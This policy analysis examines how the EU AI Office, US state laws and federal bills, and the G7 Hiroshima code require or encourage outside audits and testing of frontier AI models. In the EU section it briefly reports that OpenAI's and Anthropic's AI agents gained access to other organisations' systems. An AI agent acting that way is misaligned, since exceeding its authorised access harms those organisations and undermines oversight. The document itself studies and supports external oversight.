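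Published outside evaluations don't always match the code's terms. The UK's AI Security Institute had four days with GPT-6.2 Astra before its release, a fifth of the time the code describes as appropriate for most evaluations. OpenAI may still have kept its promise, because other evaluators may have had longer and the institute may not have been testing under the code. But customers can't tell from the institute's results whether OpenAI met the code's standard.

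The AI Office has been able to investigate such questions since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, obtain access to models for evaluation, and require a provider to reduce risks. As a last resort, it can ask a provider to restrict or withdraw a model. It can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). For a company with €10 billion in turnover, the maximum fine would be €300 million, hundreds of times the estimated price of a basic outside audit.

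The AI Office prefers to start with informal talks about compliance. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for providers of models with systemic risk. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said the Commission wanted to know how much access developers give to external evaluators and what they do with outside safety recommendations, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Only some providers received these questions, because the Commission was already in close contact with others. A company that doesn't answer gets a second request and can then face a fine.

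OpenAI and Anthropic received requests after their AI agents gained access to other organisations' systems in the summer. The AI Office had found that the documents they voluntarily disclosed were insufficient, according to a Euronews report relayed in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. In November the Commission asked both companies for more details, including how they had changed their risk assessments (Uuk, 2026, in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

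Requests for information can reveal that an evaluation is missing, but not whether a provider has described its model accurately. In an open letter summarised by Uuk, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain complain that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify evaluation results and to follow up requests for information with model evaluations, fines and market removal where necessary.

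The AI Office would need more people to do that. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff just before enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic took 28 person-weeks. If checking one kind of risk in one model took that long, covering the 33 models above the compute threshold in July 2025 would occupy about 20 people for a year. Checking all four kinds of risk would take about 80. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter had asked for 100 people in the AI Office's safety unit.

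## How American laws and bills tie audits to the size of the developer

American laws and bills mostly call for outside audits of the company, and whether a company needs one depends largely on its revenue and spending. The EU code instead calls for outside evaluations of the model, triggered mainly by the computing power used to train it.

### Following the plan or being safe

Suppose a developer's safety plan says that staff will test each new model's knowledge of biological weapons, and that the company won't release a model that scores above 60. An outsider could check three things:

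- **Compliance:** did staff run the test, and did the company hold back every model that scored above 60?
- **Adequacy:** are the test and the limit good enough to protect the public?
- **Danger:** can the outsider get the model to help with a weapon?

A compliance audit checks whether a company followed its own plan, so a company that fully follows a weak plan passes even if its model is dangerous, and a company with a harmless model can fail because it skipped a test it had promised. Compliance is the easiest of the three to check.

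The table sorts the main American rules by what they require an outsider to check.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | What an outsider must check |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force | Nothing |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Nothing |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Signed; audits start in 2028 | Compliance |
| FRONTIER bill, large developers | Before Congress | Compliance |
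| FRONTIER bill, very large developers | Before Congress | Compliance and adequacy |
| MONITOR bill | Before Congress | Models, before the government approves their release |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Danger, with government evaluators as the testers |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Not defined |

### Three state laws, one audit

Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The law applies only to developers above both a revenue and a compute threshold, and the audits check their compliance with it.

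If an audit costs $1 million and another $1 million in staff time, a developer would save less by skipping it than the $3 million maximum penalty that NetChoice cited. The state can also easily notice a missing audit. A superficial audit would be much harder to detect, and the earlier evidence on how companies choose auditors suggests that this is the greater danger.

California and New York regulate much the same companies but don't require an audit. California's SB 53, which has applied since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, a plan for managing catastrophic risks that must describe how they use outside assessors. It also protects whistleblowers and requires developers to report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act requires a published framework too, but developers must report incidents within 72 hours and can be fined up to $1 million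 for a first violation, according to *New York RAISE Act* (2026) from The Paypers, a payments news site. An early draft of the New York bill required a yearly outside audit, but legislators dropped that requirement from the final law.

Without an audit, a state learns that a company has broken its own safety plan mainly from the company, an employee or an accident. California's whistleblower protections partly make up for this, because employees know things that aren't in any published framework. But an employee has to notice the breach and decide to risk a career by reporting it, whereas an auditor checks every year.

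### The FRONTIER bill's three tiers

The most detailed American proposal is the FRONTIER bill. Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced it in the House of Representatives with four colleagues on 23 July 2026, according to the Office of Rep. Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). Trahan has since revised it, but the thresholds and procedures below come from the July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

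All three tiers cover only developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. The developer's revenue and spending then determine its tier.

| Tier | Revenue over 36 months | AI spending over 36 months | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Any | A transparency report for each new or substantially modified model; incident reports within 72 hours |
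| Large | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | A public safety framework; a yearly compliance audit |
| Very large | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Continuing assessment by a licensed IVO |

A developer enters a tier only if it meets both financial thresholds, and it must also fulfill the duties of the tiers below. The bill combines the figures of a developer and its affiliates, so a company can't avoid these duties by moving its AI laboratory into a subsidiary.

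The lowest tier requires no outside checks. In their transparency reports, developers must give the results of any catastrophic risk assessment made under their framework and state the extent of third-party involvement, which can be none.

#### The yearly audit

A large developer must hire a third party every year to check whether it has followed its safety framework. The auditor needs no licence, but must have "demonstrated competence" and experience working with experts on frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The developer still chooses and pays the auditor, an arrangement that failed in Gujarat.

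The auditor gets access to staff, systems and unredacted records. To protect its secrets, the developer may require the auditor to read documents on its premises and may restrict note-taking. In the report, the auditor must state whether the developer has "substantially complied", explain any material departures from the framework, and assess the developer's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It must also describe and justify its redactions, and give the government the full version.

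This audit can indirectly lead to outside testing. The developer has to explain in its framework how it uses a third party to assess whether a model might cross its risk thresholds and whether its safeguards work. The auditor then checks only that the developer did the outside testing it promised, whether that was six weeks of red-teaming or a short review by one consultant. A developer that promises more has more ways to fail the audit. The bill would limit this problem by having a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, set minimum requirements for frameworks.

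#### Continuing assessment by a licensed verifier

A very large developer must also retain an IVO, which judges whether the framework and the company's safeguards are adequate. The IVO covers models the developer uses only internally as well as those it releases. An applicant for a licence must submit its proposed benchmarks and methods, and the Under Secretary decides whether they are good enough. The bill itself doesn't prescribe a test of each model.

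The assessment works as follows:

1. The IVO reports at least every six months. It sends its report to the government and the developer at the same time.
2. The developer has 14 days to tell the IVO how it will correct any faults.
3. Within another seven days, the IVO gives its opinion on whether those corrections are adequate.
4. Within 30 days of receiving the first report, the developer sends the government a response that includes this opinion, and publishes a redacted version of the report.

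If new information shows that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds, the IVO must report it within seven days. If the IVO finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use, initially for up to 45 days, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*.

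This procedure fixes two weaknesses of voluntary assessments. The developer can't soften a draft before the government sees it, because both receive the report at the same time. The developer also has to respond to the findings. A very large developer that refused to hire an IVO could face a penalty of $1 million a day.

The standard the IVO applies is much less precise. A developer's safeguards are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. Suppose an IVO expects a model to bring $50 billion in benefits and sees a 1% chance that it causes $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, so on a simple reading the model passes, although many people would refuse a 1% chance of such a disaster. Another IVO might put the chance at 6% and fail the same model. NetChoice's complaint that Illinois never defined an "unreasonable"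 risk applies even more strongly here, because the IVO has to judge the risk itself.

The bill also protects IVOs from most lawsuits. If a model that an IVO has assessed causes a catastrophe, people can sue the IVO only for death or serious physical injury, and only if they prove willful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. This should help attract verifiers to a new market where liabilities could be ruinous. But accounting researchers have suggested that fear of lawsuits helps keep auditors honest, and the bill removes much of that fear.

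It relies on the licence instead. An IVO loses its licence if models it has verified turn out to lack acceptable safeguards, unless it had identified the fault and recommended an adequate correction that the developer failed to make. This rule gives the IVO a strong reason to look for faults, but it may also encourage an IVO to list every conceivable weakness to protect itself, which would make serious warnings harder to spot.

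#### When there are too few verifiers

The duty to hire an IVO begins one year after the government licenses the first one with room for a client. A developer that reaches the top tier later has at least 90 days. The delay is a sensible precaution against a shortage, but a single IVO with room for one client would start the one-year period for every very large developer. The bill also requires GAO to report each year on how many IVOs there are, whether they can meet demand and how independent they are of the industry.

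The government has to be ready as well. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the July bill relies heavily on the Under Secretary but creates the position in a single line among the definitions. That official would have 180 days after the bill became law to write rules, including those for frameworks and for licensing IVOs. A delay in the licensing rules would postpone the IVO assessments, but the yearly compliance audits could start without licensed verifiers.

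### Three developers

Three invented companies show what the tiers do. Alder is a research company that has raised a lot of money but sold almost nothing. Birch sells a chatbot and is growing quickly. Cedar is a very large technology company.

| | Alder | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations used for its largest model | 4 × 10²⁶ | 2 × 10²⁶ | 10²⁷ |
| Revenue over three years | $30 million | $900 million | $60 billion |
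| Revenue in the latest year | $20 million | $400 million | $25 billion |
| AI spending over three years | $12 billion | $2.5 billion | $45 billion |
| Audit under the Illinois law | No | No | Yes |
| Tier in the FRONTIER bill | Frontier developer | Large | Very large |
| Outside checks under the FRONTIER bill | None | Yearly audit | Yearly audit, and an IVO report at least every six months |

Birch is exempt from the Illinois audit because its latest yearly revenue is below $500 million, but the FRONTIER bill easily covers it. Birch can afford the audit, which would cost about 0.24% of its average yearly spending on AI, assuming $1 million for the auditor and another $1 million in staff time. Even a company exactly at the bill's $1 billion spending threshold would pay only 0.6% of its average yearly spending. Lawmakers could therefore set the threshold much lower without making audits a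 serious burden.

Cedar would have at least three outside reports a year under the FRONTIER bill and a fourth under Illinois law. The two compliance audits would partly overlap, so Cedar would save money if both governments accepted a single report.

Alder has spent almost five times as much as Birch and trained a larger model, yet no outsider would have to check its work. It would need a yearly audit if its sales over three years passed $50 million, but it wouldn't need an IVO until those sales passed $5 billion, however much it spent in the meantime. A company could be in this position because it uses its best model for research and doesn't want to sell it, which is also when the public knows least about the model.

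### From the June draft to the November revision

The FRONTIER bill grew out of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June 2026. The draft would have required OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind to be audited every six months, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*, from Rep. Trahan's office, shows that the draft already included IVOs.

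The draft counted a developer as large if its revenue in the previous calendar year exceeded $500 million, ArcaMax reports. Even its basic category covered only developers with more than $50 million in revenue, while California and New York set no revenue minimum for theirs, according to FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The draft would not have covered Alder at all.

The July bill kept a check every six months for the largest companies, through the IVO's reports. It added a yearly compliance audit for those companies and for a middle tier with much lower revenue. It also removed the revenue condition from the basic tier, so Alder would at least have to publish transparency reports.

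Critics of the June draft objected mainly that it would freeze state laws on AI development for three years. In July, Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal safety framework for frontier AI so far, but thought it would do more harm than good unless Congress narrowed the freeze. The July bill narrowed it. According to Policy Gradients, a policy newsletter that supports the bill, it would override new state laws on third-party audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models, but mostly leave states free to regulate how people use AI. The sponsors' summary gave SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as examples of the laws it targeted. Federal audits might therefore have replaced the Illinois audits before the first Illinois audit took place.

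On 19 November, Trahan released a summary of a revised bill and said the full text would follow, according to Targeted News Service. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the new version no longer overrides stronger state laws. It still relies on IVOs and gives the government power to block dangerous models, but it sets no binding federal safety standards. The bill may have lost its Republican support because of the revision. Obernolte is still discussing it with Trahan but has not formally signed on to the new version.

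### Government approval and government testers

Two other proposals give the government a larger role. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR bill would require developers to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. IVOs would evaluate models, as in the FRONTIER bill, but the FRONTIER bill would let a developer release a model unless the government intervenes.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and one Republican in the House, comes closest to mandatory external testing. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before release or internal use. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three proposals but object that most of its measures would start only after 18 months.

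SAFE would avoid the conflict of interest that arises when a company chooses and pays its own tester. But the government would have to recruit enough people to work inside every leading developer, and the EU's experience with a 36-person evaluation unit suggests that this would be hard. IVOs can grow with demand more easily, since developers pay them.

### The White House accord

The promise by six companies to hire auditors by the end of 2026 comes from a voluntary accord that they signed with President Trump in September. The accord contained four commitments but no deadlines. The companies and the government's AI task force have now agreed on dates, which Stan lists:

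| By the end of | What each company should have done |
|---|---|
| December 2026 | Set up its own safety monitoring team, engaged an outside auditor, and published a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
| January 2027 | Adopted basic standards for those controls and tried to convene independent directors to check compliance |

The auditors are due a month before the standards, so at first they may have little to check a company against. They also have no deadline for finishing, and the gaps Desai pointed out, over who counts as qualified and independent, remain. The published deadlines include no assurance level or other required depth, so a company could keep its promise by signing a contract on 31 December for a narrow review of its paperwork.

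The accord could still be useful as preparation. Companies that hire auditors now will learn what an audit involves before Illinois requires one in 2028, and the auditors will gain experience. Both benefits depend on the companies choosing serious audits, which no law yet requires.

### Is size a good measure of risk?

The sponsors of the FRONTIER bill defend its tiers as a way to focus on the companies that matter most. Scott Franklin, one of its Republican cosponsors, said that "not every AI developer should be regulated the same way", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Andrew Freedman, head of Fathom, a non-profit that promotes independent verification, welcomed the bill because, he argued, fixed rules can't keep up with AI but a "competitive market of independent verifiers" could (quoted by Capitol Releases).

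Tying audits to a developer's size spares small firms the cost, and size is easy to verify. Spending on AI is harder to measure than revenue, but the bill counts it the same way however a company treats it for accounting or tax purposes, which prevents the common trick of reclassifying spending to avoid an audit. The bill covers only frontier developers, which it defines by a compute threshold, and uses size to decide how closely to check them.

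The weakness of any revenue threshold is that low revenue doesn't make a developer's model safer. A small company may have fewer safety staff and weaker security than a large one, so an outside check could find more problems there.

The case for sparing small firms doesn't justify the revenue threshold, though. Alder spent $12 billion, so it can't claim that it can't afford a $1 million audit. The spending threshold already exempts companies with little money, so the revenue threshold mainly exempts those that spend heavily and sell little. Congress could drop the revenue threshold or let either threshold trigger the duty. Either change would put Alder in the top tier and leave Birch's position the same.

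A harder case is the company with 30 employees from the earlier example, which built a very capable model with only 5 × 10²⁴ operations. It is below every threshold in the FRONTIER bill, and the Under Secretary couldn't extend the rules to cover it. The bill requires the Under Secretary to set thresholds that cover the developers whose work poses a catastrophic risk, taking into account that training is becoming more efficient. As it does, a dangerous model needs less computing power, which is a reason to lower the threshold, but the July text allows the Under Secretary only to raise it. The European Commission's power to designate smaller models is one way around this.

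## How a testing requirement could fit into an international code of conduct

No G7 official can extend the Hiroshima code to a model that its wording doesn't cover. The G7 monitor the code through a questionnaire that organisations answer voluntarily. The answers show how differently companies interpret the request for external testing, and a drafter could use them as a starting point for a testing requirement.

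### The questionnaire

In March 2024 the G7 asked the OECD, an organisation of 38 mostly rich countries, to find a way to monitor how developers apply the code. Seventeen organisations, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, helped design a questionnaire for this purpose, according to the OECD's *The G7 Hiroshima AI Process*. Twenty organisations in ten countries tried out a draft between 19 July and 6 September 2024. The G7 Italian Presidency's *Towards a Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process Code of Conduct Reporting Framework* summarises their feedback. Fourteen wanted the OECD to merge repetitive questions, and nine wanted it to explain key terms, such as "advanced AI systems" and "unreasonable risks". Four worried about having to disclose confidential information.

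The final version, launched in February 2025, is less specific about external testing than the draft. In the OECD's *Pilot phase* (2024), organisations could tick "independent external tests" on a list of methods, and there was a separate question about how they conducted such tests. In the final version, they describe their testing in general, with red-teaming as the example, and state separately whether they use "external independent expertise" to identify, assess and evaluate risks. A company could truthfully answer yes because a professor had advised it on which risks to consider, even if nobody outside the company had run the model. The OECD may only have wanted a shorter form, but it dropped the question that would have shown most directly whether outsiders test companies' models.

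### What the companies reported

Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI filed their first Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) reports on 15 April 2025. The table compares their answers about external testing. The page counts come from *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a study of the first 24 reports for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank.

| | Anthropic | Microsoft | OpenAI |
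|---|---|---|---|
| Pages | 10 | 60 | 30 |
| Outside testers | Refers readers to its website | Specialist evaluators, whom it does not name | The American and British government institutes, METR, Apollo, and a network of individual experts |
| When they take part | Refers readers to its website | Before it deploys highly capable models, "as appropriate" | Before deployment, and sometimes afterwards |
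| Example | None | Experts helped to write test questions | More than 100 outside red-teamers tested GPT-4o |

OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) has the most detail. Red-teamers who together spoke 45 languages had access to successive versions of GPT-4o for several months before its release. METR and Apollo, a group that tests models for deceptive behaviour, examined a later model, o1. OpenAI reports such findings "where possible and relevant", so the company decides what is relevant.

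According to Microsoft's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), product teams generally red-team their own lower-risk products, while a central Microsoft team that is independent of them red-teams the high-risk ones. Outsiders help evaluate the most capable models for dangerous abilities in weapons, cyber attacks and advanced autonomy, but only "as appropriate", which makes their involvement optional. This is consistent with the view Microsoft had sent the German government a week earlier, that external assessment should be voluntary.

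Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshama AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) answers the questions on external testing only by referring readers to the company's online Transparency Hub. This avoids writing everything twice, but Anthropic can edit the website at any time, so the report is a poor record of what the company did in April 2025. Bogen and colleagues found that a third of the reports used links extensively, and they recommend that companies answer within the form, even if that means copying text from elsewhere.

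All three companies could say that they follow Action 1, although only OpenAI's report names outside testers and a model they tested. Even that report doesn't list every model and who tested it. Bogen and colleagues classify only one of the first 24 reports as mainly about specific models. Thirteen describe company-wide practice, and ten mix the two. A customer usually can't learn from these reports whether outsiders tested a particular model.

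The OECD doesn't "review, screen, verify, or redact" what companies submit. It lets participants use a HAIP brand, which is not a certification that they comply with the code. Bogen and colleagues also found most answers too general to verify. Many companies didn't clearly separate what they already did from what they planned to do, and few gave figures such as error rates.

The first round of reporting ended with 25 reports, and the second had produced 35 by late November 2026. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI reported in both. Ten of the 35 came from French organisations, including the Paris transport operator RATP. No French organisation had reported in the first round. This broader membership is partly deliberate. The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* explains that version 2.0 is also meant for organisations that deploy AI. The G7 have revised the questionnaire but have left the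 code unchanged.

### What a drafter has to decide

The G7 would first need a rule for when the testing requirement applies, one that companies can follow without a regulator. Habuka and Socol de la Osa propose a common vocabulary, a list of typical risks and a framework that sorts AI systems by their potential for harm. They suggest that the framework borrow from the EU's list of high-risk uses and its class of general-purpose models with systemic risk. Adopting that class would give the term "advanced" in the G7 code a measurable meaning for the first time, because the class starts from a compute threshold.

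The compute threshold should be in an annex that the G7's digital ministers can update every year. If training compute for leading models doubles every six months, it has grown about 80-fold since the code came out, so a threshold in the main text would already be out of date. An annex could also list individual models below the threshold that turn out to be unusually capable.

Exemptions are harder to write for the Hiroshima code than for the EU code, whose signatories have to justify them to the AI Office. The Hiroshima code has no such office, so its exemptions have to depend on facts that readers can check. For example, a developer could state that outsiders tested version 4 in March and that version 4.1 scores no higher on six specified benchmarks. A rival or a journalist could show that claim to be false, which they couldn't do with a mere opinion that the model poses little risk.

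The code also has to define a qualified tester. The simplest solution is to accept government institutes and any private tester that a G7 government has accredited. Until governments accredit testers, the code could require that a tester own no shares in the developer, charge a fee that doesn't depend on the result, and earn no more than a set fraction of its income from any one developer. A limit of one-fifth would exclude every tester with fewer than five paying clients, probably including most new testers. The G7 could start with a limit of one-half and lower it as the market grows.

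On publication, Habuka and Socol de la Osa want a standard format for transparency reports and suggest a British one, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, as a model. For external testing, a useful entry could be very short:

- the tester's name and who paid for the work
- the exact version tested, and the dates
- the kind of access the tester had
- the risks it examined
- what it found, in general terms
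- what the developer changed as a result
- whether the developer could edit or block the tester's report

None of this would normally help an attacker or reveal a trade secret. Disclosing it would also make some verification easy, because the OECD could send the entry to the tester and ask whether it is correct. That check would catch a developer that described a two-day visit as a full evaluation, though it wouldn't show that the test was any good. Bogen and colleagues make a related proposal that each report state which parts were independently audited, by whom, when, and with what findings.

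Companies may resist if the entries make comparison too easy. Bogen and colleagues note that University of Tokyo researchers interviewed 11 organisations that took part in the first round, and that the researchers' idea of ranking or scoring the reports met objections. A list of facts is less threatening to companies than a score, although journalists could turn the list into a score.

Finally, the drafter must decide what happens when a signatory doesn't comply. The G7 can't fine companies, but it could use "comply or explain", a rule common in corporate governance codes, which would require a company that skips a test to publish its reason. If a company neither tests nor explains, the OECD could mark the entry as missing and withdraw the brand after a few months. A false entry could have legal consequences even though the code is voluntary, because many countries prohibit companies from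 misleading their customers.

### Three sample clauses

The following clauses illustrate how three of the positions in this debate would read in the code. None comes from an official draft.

> *Illustration A, external testing optional.* Developers should test advanced AI systems before release. They are encouraged to involve independent external testers where they consider this useful.

> *Illustration B, external testing for high-risk uses.* Before an organisation supplies an advanced AI system for a use listed in Annex 1, it should have an independent external tester evaluate the system for that use.

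> *Illustration C, external testing by default.* A developer should have an independent external tester evaluate any model above the threshold in Annex 2 before releasing it. The developer may skip this testing only if (a) external testers have already evaluated a model at least as capable, and the new model adds no material risk, or (b) it has approached every tester on the OECD's list and none is available on ordinary terms. A developer that skips testing should publish its reasons before release. An exemption under (b) ends when a tester becomes available.

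Suppose a company has trained a general-purpose model called Lark, which is above the threshold in Annex 2. In the company's own tests, Lark broke into a simulated network in 2 of 10 attempts, while the company's previous model always failed. The staff rate the risk as moderate. The company wants to sell Lark as a general assistant, which is not a use listed in Annex 1.

Under clause A, the company may decide that its own staff know enough and release Lark without an outside test, while still complying fully with the code.

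Clause B doesn't require an outside test either, because the assistant has no listed purpose. Three months later, a supplier builds a tool on Lark that helps hospitals decide which patients to treat first. That use is on the list, so the supplier needs an outside test. The testers check whether the tool misjudges patients. They have no reason to look for hacking ability, which any customer has been able to use since the release.

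Clause C requires a test before release. Exemption (a) doesn't apply, because Lark is better at hacking than any of the company's models that outsiders have tested. If a tester is available, the company will have to wait about four weeks or start earlier. The testers might find that Lark succeeds far more often with better tools, in which case the company can strengthen its safeguards before the release. They might also just confirm the company's result, at a cost to the company of several hundred thousand dollars.

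| | Clause A | Clause B | Clause C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lark as a general assistant | Company decides | No outside test | Outside test |
| Minor update to Lark a month later | Company decides | No outside test | Exempt, with published reasons |
| Hospital tool built on Lark | Supplier decides | Outside test | No test beyond Lark's own |
| Note-taking app on a small model | Company decides | No outside test | No outside test |

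Clause C applies to models, not to what other companies build on them, so it does not cover the hospital tool. The G7 could adopt clauses B and C together, since they apply to different organisations and require tests for different faults.

Exemption (a) always compares a new model with one that outsiders have tested, so that small increases in risk can't add up unnoticed. People could still disagree about what counts as "material", but readers would at least see the company's reasons.

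### One test for several countries

A developer that sells in seven countries may be asked for a test by each one. Under mutual recognition, each country accepts tests done by qualified testers in the others. The countries have to agree on how to measure a model, but each can decide how to respond to the results. If testers in Japan report that a model completes 30% of a set of hacking tasks, Canada could accept the figure and still demand stronger safeguards than Japan does.

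An international testing requirement only works if testers use common methods. If one country's testers give a model five attempts at a task and another's give it 50, they could honestly report opposite results for a model that rarely succeeds. *AI Standards for Global Impact*, from the UN's telecommunications agency, the ITU, compares AI testing today to buying a car from a dealer who answers every question about speed or safety with praise instead of numbers. A common method would specify the tasks, the tools, the number of attempts and how to report uncertainty.

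Governments also need a reason to trust one another's testers. Laboratories in other industries have had an international arrangement for this since 2001. National accreditation bodies examine one another, and each accredits laboratories in its own country. The other bodies treat those laboratories' results as equivalent to results from the laboratories they accredit themselves. AI testing could use the same structure, but it would first need national bodies that accredit testers of frontier models. The EU's AI Office has only presented a plan to score such testers.

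Sharing tests and results securely is the hardest part. Tests for nuclear or biological weapons may rely on secret knowledge, and a detailed report on a model's hacking skills could serve as a manual for attackers. A developer may also object to a foreign government seeing its unreleased models. Countries could share a short signed result and keep the questions and answers secret, but then other countries would have to trust more of what they couldn't check.

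Partial recognition would avoid some repeated testing. Suppose a full test takes 20 days, of which five involve secret material. If four countries each run the whole test, they need 80 days of testing. If they share the results of the 15 days that involve no secret material and each run only the secret part, they need 35. This saves the developer more than half the work, and no government has to show its secrets to another.

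The government institutes have begun to cooperate but are far from fully recognising each other's test results. They started an international network in November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In their first joint exercise, on an open model from Meta, they learned that seemingly small differences in method could change the results. Developers also work with several institutes separately. Microsoft, for example, has worked on evaluation with the American, British, Australian and Singaporean institutes, according to SecurityBrief Asia. There seems to be no agreement yet that lets one institute's test replace another's. A modest start would be to recognise results on open models, because every institute can download the weights and repeat another's test to check the result.

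### Who would sign, and who would be missing

A developer that dislikes clause C can refuse to sign the code, and how much this matters depends on which developers refuse. Suppose 20 developers have models above the threshold. All 20 would sign a code with clause A, and six would use outside testers anyway. If eight refuse to sign a code with clause C, the other 12 must test or justify an exemption, so the number using outside testers could double. But the eight would also make none of the code's other commitments, such as reporting incidents, and they may be the ones that most need an outside test.

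The EU code is encouraging on this point, because most of the relevant providers signed it even though it makes external evaluation the default. But signing it also makes it easier for them to show compliance with a binding law, an incentive the G7 can't offer. A company that signs a stricter Hiroshima code mainly gains a better reputation, and so far that hasn't been enough to persuade everybody. Fewer than half of the 17 organisations that helped design the questionnaire answered it in the first round, according to Bogen and colleagues, and Meta and Mistral AI were among those that did not.

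The G7 could limit the losses by letting developers sign the testing clause separately, much as Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety chapter of the EU code. A developer that objects to the testing clause would then keep its other promises, and the public could see which developers had accepted outside testing. But refusing outside testing would also become easier.

Some developers might welcome a requirement. Anthropic (2026) proposed in June that governments oblige frontier developers to engage external evaluators and disclose the results. A company that already pays for outside tests benefits if its competitors have to pay too. Others will probably resist. BSA, which according to CAIDP is among the organisations that support the code, asked the G7 in 2023 to delete the reference to external testing.

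Developers outside the G7 are a bigger gap. Habuka and Socol de la Osa point out that most companies developing advanced AI are based in a G7 country, but several of the strongest are Chinese. No Chinese company appears on the OECD's list of reports. In the first round, none could have taken part, because the OECD accepted reports only from countries that belong to it or to the Global Partnership on AI, or that have adopted its AI recommendation. China meets none of these conditions.

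The G7 can still address Chinese models. Clause B applies to whoever supplies a system for a listed use, so it would cover a German company that builds a hiring tool on a Chinese model. When a developer publishes a model's weights, any institute can test the model without the developer's permission. The testing would come too late to prevent the release, but the institute could warn hospitals, banks and governments before they install the model.

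### How a voluntary code gains force

Buyers can make a testing commitment binding by writing it into their contracts. Bogen and colleagues suggest that governments and large companies count a good HAIP report in a supplier's favour when they award contracts or funding. A government could go further and buy AI only from developers that comply with the testing clause. A supplier that claimed a test that never took place would then be in breach of contract, and the government could cancel the deal or sue. The condition would also apply to Chinese suppliers and to companies that never signed the code. By March 2026, 66 countries and regions had joined a group that supports the Hiroshima process. If many of them used the same condition, even a developer that cared little about the G7 would have to take it seriously.

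Business customers already take some interest in companies' answers. The OECD's *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, which relays feedback from participants, reports that some companies use their answers to inform clients and others use them to show they are ready for future regulation. Clause C would suit a contract better than the present wording because both sides could tell whether a test took place.

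Insurance could have a similar effect. Suppose a developer pays $5 million a year for insurance against claims over harm its models cause. A 10% discount for an independent test would save it $500,000, more than the estimated price of a basic audit. No insurer seems to have tied a discount to the Hiroshima code. Such a discount would be hard to price, because insurers set prices from past losses and nobody has enough data to show how much testing reduces losses. Insurers also tend to exclude or cap the largest losses, so a discount would encourage tests for ordinary faults more than for catastrophic ones.

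National law gives a code the most force. Habuka and Socol de la Osa write that governments can refer to the code in a law, copy its content or formally adopt it. Japan has written the G7's Hiroshima principles for advanced AI into its guidelines for business, but those guidelines are also voluntary. In June 2025, CAIDP urged the G7's leaders to turn the principles into enforceable rules.

A legislature that copied clause C would have to add a regulator and a penalty, but it could keep the threshold, the exemptions and the definition of a tester. If several countries copied the clause and recognised one another's testers, a developer could satisfy all of them with one test. Copying the present wording would achieve much less, because courts in different countries might well interpret "commensurate to the risks" differently.
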